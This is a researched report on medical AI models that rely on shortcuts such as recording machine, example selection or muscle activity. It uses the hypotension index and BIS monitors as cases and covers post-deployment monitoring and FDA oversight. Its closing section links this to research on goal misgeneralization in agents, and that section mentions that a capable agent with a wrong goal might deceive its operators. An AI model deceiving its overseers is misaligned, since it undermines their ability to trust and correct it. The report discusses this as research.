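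Before the vote, the two sides disagreed about whether these duties should apply to medical devices. Industry groups wanted a single procedure under the device rules. The European Parliament supported them, but the Council wanted parallel rules and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. Health Action International had warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that under the Parliament's version, medical AI would still be labelled "high-risk" but would have no meaningful high-risk obligations. Machinery did get the separate treatment that device makers wanted, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*.

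The dispute may reopen before 2028. The new law lets the European Commission limit duties that duplicate the device rules, as long as the level of protection stays the same. In December 2025, the Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. For shortcut learning, which law applies matters less than whether anyone must report results by site and machine, and neither law specifies this.

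### How much evidence to demand

Regulators reasonably test whether a model's output is accurate in the people the product is meant for, because a patient benefits from a correct result however the model reached it. If a model does equally well at four health systems, an elaborate study of its internal workings might add cost but little safety.

More evidence can also take a very long time to collect. The earlier of Ceribell's two seizure products detects status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that needs urgent treatment. For its clearance, Ceribell gathered a year of recordings from six hospitals, and only 10 of the 350 patients had the condition. Carter and colleagues planned for 617 patients with a low ejection fraction. Finding that many patients with status epilepticus at the same six hospitals would have taken about 60 years.

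Delay can also harm patients. Ceribell's summary argues that a neurologist may take 12 to 24 hours to read an EEG, although treatment is urgent. It concludes that if the software fails, the patient is "no worse off" than without it. This is too optimistic, since a doctor who would have treated a patient on suspicion might wait after a false negative. But it is fair in principle to compare the software with current care, which is often poor. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* (Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz, 2026) cites a study in which 39% of automatic ECG readings were wrong. That supports faster access to better software, but it also shows that software in routine use can perform badly.

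In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the business case for restraint, warning that badly calibrated rules, "in either direction", could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The letter concerns generative AI, but ECG and EEG companies face the same trade-off.

The argument for testing only accuracy relies on a weak assumption, that the test hospitals resemble the ones that will use the product. Data from four health systems can all contain the same shortcut, and ten cases spread over six hospitals are too few to reveal a difference between those hospitals. Neither the Anumana summaries nor the one for Ceribell's seizure detector reports a test that changed only the recording conditions.

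It is also hard to tell from the public record how often reviewers catch such a dependence. The FDA publishes summaries for devices it clears through 510(k). If a reviewer noticed that a model worked on only one manufacturer's machines, the company might withdraw the application, collect more data or narrow the list of compatible machines, and the summary wouldn't have to explain why. Anumana's list of compatible machines shows that a clearance can specify hardware, but not whether a reviewer or the company first saw the need for the list.

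Some improvements would take little work. Anumana and Ceribell had already analyzed their results by site, and Anumana also by machine. One more table could give the number of patients, the sensitivity, the specificity and the share of rejected recordings for each group, with false alarms per hour replacing specificity for seizure detectors. Hospitals could then look up their own machine before buying.

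## Two authorised monitors whose readings followed something else

Clearance summaries rarely show what a product's readings follow, but outside researchers have tested this for some products that have been on the market for years. Two of these are operating-room monitors. The Hypotension Prediction Index, which the FDA authorized through the De Novo route in 2018, warns that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall too low. The bispectral index, which the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route in 1996, estimates from the EEG how deeply a patient is anesthetized. Both monitors' readings followed something other than what they were meant to track, though in neither case was it traces of a particular machine or hospital.

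### A warning of low blood pressure

Anaesthetists watch the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat. For its Hypotension Prediction Index, Edwards Lifesciences originally defined hypotension as a MAP below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. The software analyses the pressure wave from a catheter in the wrist artery and displays a number from 0 to 100. Above 85, an alarm warns that hypotension is likely within 15 minutes. The index is authorised as additional information, and doctors are not supposed to base treatment on it alone.

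The index is a logistic regression. Enevoldsen and Vistisen (2022) report in *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* that the index's developers examined 3,022 features of the pressure wave and about 2.6 million combinations of them, and kept 23. Edwards has not disclosed which 23 they kept.

The FDA's De Novo summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) Feature Software*, reports two tests on stored recordings. In 52 surgical patients from Edwards's archive, sensitivity was 83.7%, specificity 99.8% and AUROC 0.95. In 204 patients from a university hospital, the figures were 65.8%, 99.4% and 0.88. Edwards also tested the device on five pigs, lowering their blood pressure by bleeding them or giving them a drug.

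A specificity above 99% means the index almost never gave a false warning. Many things can lower blood pressure during surgery, including blood loss and the surgeon's movements, and an alarm can hardly predict all of them several minutes ahead. In an editorial, Wijeysundera (2022) called such accurate prediction "not impossible, but arguably unlikely".

### How the choice of examples can make a threshold look perfect

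Enevoldsen and Vistisen found a likely explanation in the methods section of the 2018 development paper. The index's developers trained and tested it on readings that came before hypotension and readings that didn't. They took the first kind 5, 10 or 15 minutes before an episode, whatever the pressure was at that moment. They took the second kind from the middle of 30-minute stretches in which the MAP stayed above 75 mmHg.

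A reading of 70 mmHg could therefore appear only in examples that came before hypotension. During surgery, many patients at 70 mmHg stay there or recover, but the selection rule excluded all those moments.

This invented example has 1,000 moments during surgery, grouped by the current MAP.

| MAP now (mmHg) | Hypotension five minutes later | No hypotension, all moments | No hypotension, after selection |
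|---|---|---|---|
| 66–75 | 60 | 240 | 0 |
| 76–85 | 30 | 360 | 360 |
| Above 85 | 10 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 660 |

Over all 1,000 moments, a simple alarm that sounds whenever the MAP is 75 or lower would detect 60 of the 100 episodes. It would also sound in 240 of the 900 other cases, so its specificity would be 73% and only 60 of its 300 warnings (20%) would be correct. After the selection, the same alarm would still detect 60 episodes, but its specificity would be 100% and every warning would be correct. With the same alarm and the same patients, the AUROC of the three pressure bands would rise from 0.70 to 0.84.

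The actual rule was stricter than the one in the table, because it also removed moments when a patient's pressure was 80 mmHg, dipped to 72 a few minutes later and then recovered. A predictor is especially likely to give a false warning at such moments.

The selection may have damaged the index as well as its test results. The developers trained the index on examples chosen in the same way, in which a MAP below 75 always meant hypotension. Below 75, using any other feature of the wave could only make the prediction worse. *CON* (Vistisen and Enevoldsen, 2024) argues that the selection may have forced the index to learn almost only from the MAP. This remains a hypothesis because only Edwards can inspect the 23 features.

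The cue here is blood pressure, which does help to predict hypotension at any hospital, whereas the cue in a device or site shortcut has nothing to do with the patient's body. The selection of examples only exaggerated how well blood pressure predicts hypotension. Researchers at another hospital who chose their examples by the same rule would find the same exaggeration, so a good external result would not reveal it.

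### Comparing the index with the current pressure

The monitor already shows the MAP, so the index is useful only if it predicts better than the MAP does. The development paper instead compared the index with the change in MAP over a few minutes, which is a poor predictor.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen knew of eight later validation studies. Three used the original selection rule, and another three reported the same suspiciously high specificity without explaining how they chose the examples without hypotension. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index with non-invasive arterial pressure waveforms*, which used the original rule, reported an AUROC of 0.93 for predicting hypotension five minutes ahead in 305 patients. Its sensitivity and specificity, both 86%, were also calculated at a threshold of 30, but the device's alarm sounds above 85.

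Ranucci and colleagues avoided the problem by taking readings from before both kinds of event. The AUROC was 0.768, but the study had only 77 episodes of hypotension and its patients were having heart or blood vessel surgery, so this lower figure may not apply elsewhere.

Only one of the eight studies, by Davies, Vistisen and colleagues (2020), compared the index with the current MAP. The index had an AUROC of 0.926 and the MAP 0.807, which is the best evidence that the other features add something. But only the index's curve had the telltale high specificity, which is odd if both curves came from the same examples. Enevoldsen and Vistisen could not explain the difference, even though Vistisen had co-authored the earlier paper.

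Jacquet-Lagrèze and colleagues unintentionally showed how much the selection rule can raise a simple method's AUROC. They drew a straight line through the current MAP and the MAP a minute earlier, and extended it two minutes ahead. This extrapolation had an AUROC of 0.93 with the index's selection rule, but predicted no better than the current MAP without it.

The later observational study *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective in predicting* compared the index with several methods based on the MAP in 100 patients during moderate- to high-risk surgery. The index did no better than a pressure threshold. This conflicts with the 2020 result and is more convincing because the researchers set out to test whether the index merely followed the MAP.

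*Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Hypotension* reported an AUROC of 0.94 in 282 patients breathing without a ventilator. At the alarm threshold of 85, sensitivity was 100% and specificity was 79%. Specificity may be lower than the 99% in the FDA summary because this study evaluated all the index values instead of selected moments, although the patients also differed. The AUROC doesn't show how much the index adds to the current MAP, which might score nearly as high on the same recordings.

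### The company's response and the trials

The development paper had acknowledged that its test left out outcomes between 65 and 75 mmHg. It argued that this was not an important limitation, and that a warning followed by a pressure in that range might even be beneficial. This is reasonable for patient care, because a doctor may want to know that the pressure is drifting down to 68 mmHg, but it doesn't answer the objection that the MAP alone could have given the same warning.

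Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024), who included Edwards employees, later reanalysed nine earlier studies in *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*. They accepted that the original validation had excluded a "grey zone" and that evaluations should reflect real use. They therefore analysed the data both with selected examples and with a method closer to clinical use.

Meanwhile, Edwards had made the definition of hypotension adjustable, so doctors can now set the limit anywhere from 55 to 85 mmHg, in steps of 5. According to the FDA's 2023 clearance summary, Edwards did this without changing the core algorithm. This only hints that the index mostly follows the MAP, because although such an index would be easy to shift in this way, one that uses many features might be too. The summary reports that tests on clinical data were satisfactory but gives no accuracy for any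 of the new limits.

By 2022, three of four randomized trials had found that patients had less hypotension when doctors used the index. In Tsoumpa, Kyttari and colleagues (2021), *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, doctors started treatment in one group when the index reached 85. The researchers measured how far MAP was below 65 mmHg, averaged over the whole monitored period. The median was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg with standard care, in 99 patients. But the patients treated by the index also had more high blood pressure, which suggests that some received treatment they didn't need.

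The largest of the four trials, with 214 patients, found no reduction in hypotension. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, this was possibly because the anesthetists often did not act on the alerts. The warning came too late, the treatment instructions were complicated, or they ignored the alerts. If so, the result is weak evidence about the index's accuracy.

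The positive trials can't show whether the index predicts anything beyond the MAP either. If the index rises above 85 whenever the MAP falls to the low 70s, doctors who follow it will treat patients earlier and prevent some hypotension regardless. A plain MAP alarm at 75 mmHg might do the same for much less money. A trial could test this by giving the control group such an alarm.

Edwards could have found the problem before sale by using the recordings it already had to calculate the current MAP's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC on the same examples as the index's. On examples chosen by the original rule, a threshold of 75 mmHg would have had a specificity of 100%, which would have revealed that something was wrong with the examples. Edwards could then have included every moment and measured how often hypotension follows an alarm within, say, 3 to 10 minutes, and how often an alarm comes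 before hypotension. Under the FDA's special requirements for this type of device, companies must describe and justify how they selected their data, but they don't have to compare the device with a simpler predictor.

### A number for depth of anesthesia

A patient who wakes during surgery would normally move, but a muscle relaxant prevents this. Anesthetists use relaxants in 62% of general anesthetics, and about one patient in 900 later remembers being awake, according to *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures* by Halder, Juel and colleagues. A fast pulse or rising blood pressure is uncommon in reported cases of awareness, so anesthetists mostly rely on experience to choose a dose that should be enough. The Royal College of Anaesthetists calls the difficulty of detecting consciousness in a paralyzed patient the "anaesthetist's dilemma".

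The bispectral index (BIS) is one attempt to solve this problem. Electrodes on the forehead record the EEG, and a monitor converts it to a number from 0 (no detectable brain activity) to 100. The usual target for general anesthesia is 40 to 60. The original clearance for Aspect Medical Systems, reproduced in Innolitics' *A-1000 EEG MONITOR AND A-1050 EEG MONITOR (K963644)*, stated only that BIS may be "an aid in monitoring the effects of certain anesthetic agents". Its summary presents no clinical data and cites a paper that was still in preparation.

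In 2003, the FDA allowed a stronger claim for the unchanged monitor, that using BIS to guide anesthesia "may be associated with" less awareness. The main evidence in Innolitics' *MODIFICATION TO EEG MONITOR WITH BIS, MODEL A-2000 (K031694)* is B-Aware, a randomized trial of about 2,500 patients in which awareness was 82% less common with BIS. A second study found a 78% reduction, but it compared 5,057 monitored patients with patients from an earlier period, whose care may have differed in other ways.

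### How forehead muscles affect the reading

The developers built BIS by finding features of the EEG that changed as volunteers lost consciousness, and combining them in whichever way fitted best. Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, describe the calculation, which became known mainly because another researcher, Connor, reverse-engineered it. One of the main ingredients is

Beta Ratio = log (power at 30–47 hertz / power at 11–20 hertz)

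The ratio of upper-band to lower-band power falls as a patient becomes anaesthetised, and the displayed number falls with it. But in a person who is awake, more than 90% of the power above 30 hertz at the forehead comes from muscle. Suppose a muscle relaxant removes 90% of the power in the upper band and leaves the lower band unchanged. The ratio then falls to a tenth, or by 10 decibels, although brain activity has not changed.

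Anesthetics also relax the forehead muscles. Volunteers in the studies that calibrated BIS from wakefulness to loss of consciousness generally received no muscle relaxants, so muscle activity and consciousness disappeared together, and a formula that tracked either one would have fitted the data.

This cue comes from the patient's own body rather than the recording machine, and it is a real consequence of being awake, so it is present at every hospital and with every amplifier. Testing BIS on new volunteers elsewhere would have given good results as long as none of them received a muscle relaxant. The cue fails when a drug paralyzes the muscles but leaves the person conscious, which is when an anesthetist most needs a warning.

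### Low readings in people who were awake

Messner and colleagues tested this in 2003 by paralyzing three of the paper's authors without anesthetic. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an article in the newsletter Higher Plane of Anesthesia, reports that their BIS fell from 96 or 97 to lowest values between 9 and 64, then recovered as the drug wore off. The study used an early version of BIS and did not record the raw EEG, so nobody could check whether the brain signal had also changed (Higher Plane of Anesthesia, *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*).

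Schuller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers, two relaxants and two newer versions of the monitor. An inflated cuff kept the relaxant out of one forearm, so the volunteers could answer questions with hand signals. The median BIS fell to 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium. Both are above the usual target for surgery, but the lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers' readings stayed below 60 for several minutes. The raw EEG was unchanged apart from the loss of muscle and eye signals, which is strong evidence that losing the muscle signal lowered the BIS.

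Muscle activity can also raise the reading. Suxamethonium makes muscles twitch before it relaxes them. Choi, Na and colleagues had noticed that BIS jumped just after patients received the drug at the start of anesthesia, and they suspected that the twitching was the cause. *Suxamethonium induces a prompt increase in the bispectral index* (2017) reports their study of the effect in 63 people.

Schuller and colleagues played the recordings of the paralyzed volunteers into GE's Entropy, a competitor to the BIS monitor, and its readings fell as well.

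Halder and colleagues separated muscle activity from awareness by recording six volunteers in three conditions: awake, awake but paralyzed, and sedated and paralyzed. The first two differ only in muscle activity, and the last two only in sedation. The researchers trained classifiers on the first and third conditions, in which muscle activity and awareness always went together, much as country and diagnosis did in the combined SaMi-Trop and PTB-XL data. They then tested each classifier on people it had not seen.

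| EEG feature | Awake but paralyzed segments that the classifier recognized as aware |
|---|---|
| Complexity (how hard the signal is to compress) | 0% |
| Power above 30 hertz | 1% |
| Alpha power (8–13 hertz) | 93% |

Complexity and high-frequency power had separated the two training conditions almost perfectly. Alpha power separated them slightly less well but remained mostly accurate in the test, probably because muscle activity contributes little at those frequencies. With six volunteers, the confidence interval for the 93% runs from 44% to 97%. Alpha rhythms also respond differently to other anesthetics. The study did not test BIS itself, and the researchers could not confirm that the sedated volunteers were unconscious.

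### What defenders of the monitor can say

Part of the monitor's defense is that it displays muscle activity separately. A bar on the screen shows the power between 70 and 100 hertz over the last ten seconds, so an anesthetist can see when muscle activity may be raising the BIS. But after a muscle relaxant, the bar will be low whether the patient is asleep or awake, so it can't show that a BIS of 50 is falsely low.

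Another argument is that nobody uses the monitor on patients who have received a relaxant without an anesthetic. The newsletter article cites two studies in which a relaxant barely changed BIS under propofol, but the patients' readings were already between 40 and 50. Schuller and Ly note that muscle activity is usually minimal or absent during balanced anesthesia, so the relaxant had little to remove. These results support using BIS in patients who are already well anesthetized, but they don't apply to a patient who wakes up paralyzed because the propofol line has come loose.

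The article also points out that Connor's version of the algorithm doesn't deliberately measure muscle activity, but a formula based on power at 30–47 hertz will respond to it anyway.

The strongest evidence for the monitor comes from trials in patients. The article counts at least six in which BIS reduced awareness, and they did not exclude muscle relaxants. But two of them compared BIS with alarms based on the concentration of anesthetic gas in the patient's breath, so they don't show an advantage over ordinary care. Medtronic's *Patient-Specific Drug Titration* still promotes BIS as a way to help reduce awareness. The volunteer studies don't refute that claim, because a monitor can prevent some cases by drawing attention to high readings even if some of its low readings are wrong. However, one patient in the B-Aware trial was fully aware although BIS never rose above 55, and two later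 trials reported eight cases of awareness with BIS below 60.

Schuller and Ly therefore recommend giving a standard dose, using BIS as an extra alarm and looking at the raw EEG, but not lowering the dose solely because the BIS reading is low. This seems right, because an unexpectedly high reading can prompt a useful check, whereas a low reading in a paralyzed patient is much weaker evidence of unconsciousness. It is unclear how often muscle relaxants hide awareness in practice. The newsletter article proposes a trial comparing surgery with and without BIS in patients who stay deeply paralyzed throughout.

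Giving a few awake volunteers a muscle relaxant and reading the monitor would have exposed the problem before the first sale. Messner and colleagues needed only three people, but their paper appeared seven years after the first clearance. The experiment is unpleasant, and one of the 2015 volunteers, an anesthesia provider who knew what to expect, said, "I honestly felt that I was going to die". Companies no longer need to repeat it for each new product, because they can play the existing recordings into a new monitor, as Schuller and colleagues did with Entropy, and check that its reading stays in the awake range.

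## Watching a deployed model for reliance on recording conditions

Hospitals had used the two operating-room monitors for years before outside researchers worked out what the devices were tracking. A hospital can look for such problems much sooner in its own data, but only if it stores details of how each recording was made.

### Storing, comparing and re-testing

With every output, the hospital should store the model's version, the recording machine and its software version, the filter setting, the sampling rate, the site and ward, and the time. It should also store a pointer to the original recording, so someone can later rerun the model with one thing changed.

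Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, a common format for recording each run of a medical AI model. Its nine fields cover times and system identifiers, the model, the user, the patient, the inputs, intermediate results, outputs, outcomes and feedback. No field is specifically for an ECG machine or its filter, so a hospital would have to add those details. The protocol *Longitudinal multi-night home-based sleep assessment before and after metabolic bariatric surgery* is a good example for wearables. Researchers will record the device's model, serial number, firmware (built-in software) and software version for each measurement period.

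A hospital should run the model silently on its own patients before doctors see any output. The University Hospital of Bern did this with BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory or respiratory failure in intensive care. BEACON's training data ended in 2018, and the hospital switched to a new data system in 2024. The team first tested BEACON on stored data from the new system, then ran it silently for a short time before showing its alarms to doctors in a trial. A silent run of an ECG model would quickly expose an incompatible filter setting like the one that made Carter and colleagues' software reject 1,719 ECGs.

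The hospital should compare the deployed model's results across recording machines, preferably within one ward so that the patients are similar. It should repeat the tests after any change of machine, software or filter. It should also run a second predictor alongside the model that uses only metadata, such as the machine, ward and hour. Comparing the two is most informative when machines move between wards, because the metadata-only predictor will then get worse, and so will an ECG model that relied on which machine made the recording. When each machine has recorded enough sick and healthy patients, the hospital can also reweight its records to reverse the link between machine and diagnosis, as Mussabayeva and colleagues did.

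### How many patients a comparison needs

The standard error of a measured sensitivity *s* is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of people with the disease. For a sensitivity near 0.85 and a standard error of 0.03,

*n* = 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 142

The number of recordings needed to find 142 cases depends on how common the disease is.

| Prevalence | Example from earlier studies | Recordings needed |
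|---|---|---|
| 8% | Low ejection fraction at four US health systems | about 1,800 |
| 2% | Chagas disease in the hidden test cohorts | about 7,100 |
| 0.6% | Very low ejection fraction in two Russian cities | about 23,700 |

These numbers apply to each device. A cart that makes 20 recordings a day would take almost a year to reach 7,100. Hospitals will usually have to pool recordings from carts of the same model with the same software and filter setting, which could hide a fault in a single cart.

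The 142 cases also have to come from different people. In one EEG dataset, 15,312 test trials came from only four people, and Mussabayeva and colleagues calculated that treating the trials as independent would have made the confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow.

Even with 142 cases per device, a comparison can reliably detect only large differences in sensitivity. If one device's true sensitivity is 0.85, a second device's would have to be about 0.71 for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

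The calculation assumes that everyone gets a confirmatory test, but hospitals mostly test the people a model flags. Suppose a model has 85% sensitivity and specificity, and a hospital uses it on recordings from 7,100 people, 2% of whom have the disease. The model flags about 121 of the 142 sick people and 1,044 healthy ones. If the hospital tests only the people flagged, it doesn't find the 21 cases the model missed, and the sensitivity appears to be 100%.

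The review *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reports as normal. Testing a random sample of unflagged people works here too, but it gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Testing a tenth of them would take about 590 extra tests and find about two missed cases. Scaling up gives a sensitivity of about 86%, but with only two cases the plausible range is 63% to 98%.

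### What to watch before the diagnoses arrive

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) identifies the scarcity of confirmed diagnoses as a main obstacle to monitoring. *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a review of wearable monitoring, recommends tracking several measures that don't require confirmed diagnoses: missing channels and lost connections, changes in alert rates, and whether anyone follows up on alerts. For ECG models, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends checking that alert rates and calibration stay stable across devices and settings.

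Changes in the input are the easiest to detect. A hospital can track each machine's noise level, amplitude and frequency content, which will often reveal a new filter within a day. But a change in these measurements may not affect the model, or may reflect different patients. *CFD-Guided Detection of Concept Drift in Multimodal Physiologic Signals* (2026) notes that, in health data generally, a shift can be a nuisance or a real clinical change.

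The model's scores on each device are more relevant, and the alert rate can be measured from few recordings. But a serious failure may barely change the alert rate. At the prevalence and specificity above, a model with 85% sensitivity flags 16.4% of people. If a new machine cut the sensitivity to 40%, the model would still flag 15.5%, because most alerts are false alarms. Scores can also differ between devices when the model is working properly, since a ward with sicker patients should have higher scores whatever machine it uses.

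Paired recordings are better evidence. Staff record the same patient on the old and new machines within a few minutes, so the diagnosis stays the same. They also repeat the recording on the old machine, because heartbeats and electrode positions vary, which makes scores differ a little between any two recordings. If switching machines changes the scores by more than repeating the recording does, the machine affects the model's output. That alone doesn't prove the model uses a shortcut, because the new machine's filter may have distorted a real sign of disease.

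### Deciding in advance when to withdraw the model

Hospitals should set their limits before they see the results, because a bad month is easy to explain away afterwards. The table gives one possible set of rules.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A machine, filter setting or software version that nobody has tested with the model | Hide the outputs for those recordings until someone tests it |
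| An alert rate outside the range seen in the silent run | Check the mix of patients and make paired recordings |
| Paired scores that differ by more than repeats on one machine | Hide the outputs from the new machine and look for the cause |
| A metadata-only predictor that nearly matches the model | Change only the suspected cue and see whether decisions change |
| Sensitivity on one type of machine clearly below the agreed minimum | Withdraw the model from those machines |

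"Clearly below" needs a definition. Suppose the minimum is 80% and the hospital withdraws the model only when the whole 95% confidence interval lies below that. With 142 cases, the measured sensitivity would have to drop to about 72%, so this lenient rule could leave a poor model in use. A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie above 80%, but it could remove a good model. A model with a measured sensitivity of 85% would fail because its interval would start at 79%. A reasonable compromise is to apply the strict rule before release, using the manufacturer's larger study as well as local data, and the lenient rule afterwards.

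Repeated checks also produce false alarms. Noori and colleagues tracked the gap in BEACON's AUROC between men and women over successive 18-day periods. They used a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each value exceeds its usual level plus an allowance. The total never drops below zero, and a run of small deviations can trigger a warning even if no single value would. For circulatory failure, the sum reached 0.231 in early February 2026, just above the warning level of 0.225, and then fell. They thought the cause was probably the small number of patients in each period. The warning level was also unreliable because they had estimated normal variation from only two periods.

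### Documented changes in hospitals and on wrists

The clearest published example of a deployed model relying on when a test was done comes from the Bern trial of BEACON. The model predicts circulatory failure from bedside measurements and blood tests, including lactate, which rises when the circulation fails. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, Noori and colleagues found that the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests when they are worried, so BEACON had apparently learned to treat a recent test as a sign of danger. A doctor could therefore think a patient was improving when the score had fallen only because the last test was old.

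BEACON's developers had tested for this problem before deployment. They resampled their data so that measurements came at regular intervals, and found only a minor effect. But they had excluded every moment with a missing lactate or blood pressure value, which is when old test results matter most.

The evidence from Bern isn't conclusive either. Patients who have gone 22 hours without a lactate test probably look healthier in other ways, which could justify some of the lower risk. The hospital could check this by rerunning BEACON on the stored inputs and changing only the time since the last lactate test.

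In the second case, a model at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City used PPG from a pulse oximeter to warn of worsening tetanus in 15 patients. At night, 39.8% of its alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% in the daytime. Noori and colleagues suggest that daytime nursing makes the signal more variable. The alerts also stayed frequent while patients recovered, possibly because most of the training patients came from studies that stopped recording after the fifth day in hospital. The log contains only outputs above the 50% alert threshold, so it can't be used to measure how often the model missed a deterioration.

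Software updates can change a wearable's output without any change in the sensor. Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, compared the weeks before and after an update, using data from 253 people. Recorded exercise rose by 13% after the update from watchOS 7 to 8 and fell by 9% after the next one. It had not changed in the two weeks before the first update. New features may have encouraged some people to exercise, but a health model that used exercise minutes would have received different inputs either way. According to *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*, manufacturers often update their algorithms without notice, so a hospital may not know when to re-test.

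It is hard to find published cases of a deployed ECG model failing after a hospital bought new carts or changed a filter, perhaps because such failures are rare or because few hospitals look for them. Studies outside routine use suggest how large the risk is. *From wrist to heart* (El-Medany, Birdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of models trained on one lead of hospital ECGs. Their AUROC fell by less than 0.03 at another hospital. For low ejection fraction, though, it fell from about 0.88 on hospital ECGs to 0.82 on Apple Watch recordings and 0.75 on recordings from another single-lead device. Further training on each device's recordings raised these to 0.85 and 0.86, so much of the loss probably came from the recordings rather than the patients.

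Changing the recording equipment doesn't always worsen a model's performance. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that a model built on ECGs from General Electric's data system also worked on ECGs from another vendor's system, although vendors filter the signal differently.

### Why adverse-event reports rarely reveal a shortcut

Companies and hospitals must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions involving medical devices to the FDA. A shortcut is unlikely to stand out in these reports. A model with a sensitivity of 85% misses 15 of every 100 sick people when it works as intended. If a new recording machine lowers the sensitivity to 70%, the model misses 30, but a doctor who discovers one of those patients can't tell whether the model would have caught the disease with the old machine. Many doctors would reasonably treat the miss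 as an expected error and not report it.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's reports for 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Every report omitted where the event happened, so nobody could have used them to find a fault confined to one hospital. The reports also don't include how often people used each device. *From model failure to system harm* likewise concludes that such reports can't provide a reliable rate of harm.

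Recalls are another test of the reporting system. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed the 903 devices that Windecker and colleagues had studied and found that companies had recalled 43. For 22 of the 43, they found neither an adverse-event report in the FDA's database nor a safety notice on the European regulators' websites they searched. They matched records by name and may have missed some, but about half of these recalls apparently began with something other than a public report.

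Reports can still expose a sudden, obvious failure, such as an update that makes every reading wrong. For gradual or local failures, Babic and colleagues suggest that companies tell the FDA every quarter about changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. This would be much more useful for detecting shortcuts if companies broke down the performance results by site and machine.

### What the FDA has asked companies

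*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a study in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. The products also change often. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of FDA-approved AI devices for radiology had received software updates.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) invited companies, hospitals and others to describe, by 1 December 2025, how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The FDA noted that companies mostly evaluate these devices on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked which measures people use, where their data come from, how they detect changes in inputs and outputs, and what triggers a closer investigation. It listed data inputs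 and healthcare infrastructure among the possible causes of declining performance, but did not ask about comparing results by recording device.

The request set no requirements, and the FDA said it was neither draft nor final guidance. The agency also has not finalized its broader draft guidance on AI devices.

### A model that behaves well while its cue holds

AI safety researchers study a similar failure in agents, systems that take actions instead of returning a score. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. The reward was correct, but running to the end had earned just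 as much in training. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them towards the wrong goal. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea to systems trained without rewards. Their definition concerns only behavior, so the system needn't represent a goal internally or want anything.

Signal classifiers and reinforcement learning agents have much of this problem in common. Both do well as long as the cue still accompanies the target, so more tests under the same conditions can't expose the problem. Breaking the link between cue and target in training helps both. Langosco and colleagues' agent did much better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, much as an ECG model benefits when every machine records both sick and healthy patients.

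The main difference is that a hospital can often list the likely cues, such as the machine, the filter and the ward, then change one and run the model again on the same patient. This is much harder with an open-ended agent. Even in the coin game, Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to tell whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. Agents also change their own surroundings. One of Shah and colleagues' agents became so good at chopping down trees that it destroyed nearly all of them, a situation it had rarely met while learning. BEACON may have a mild version of this problem, because patients were more likely to have a lactate test after an alarm (74% within four hours, against 60% at other times), and each new test alters its next prediction. Langosco and colleagues also warn that a highly capable agent with the wrong goal might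 deceive its operators, which isn't a concern with a network that only scores ECGs.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimize its worst shortfall across situations instead of maximizing its average reward. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can't occur if this training succeeds, but in its experiments current methods sometimes failed. Someone still has to supply situations in which the cue fails. For an ECG model, that can be as simple as recording the same patients with a different filter, but perhaps nobody knows which situations to include for an open-ended agent.
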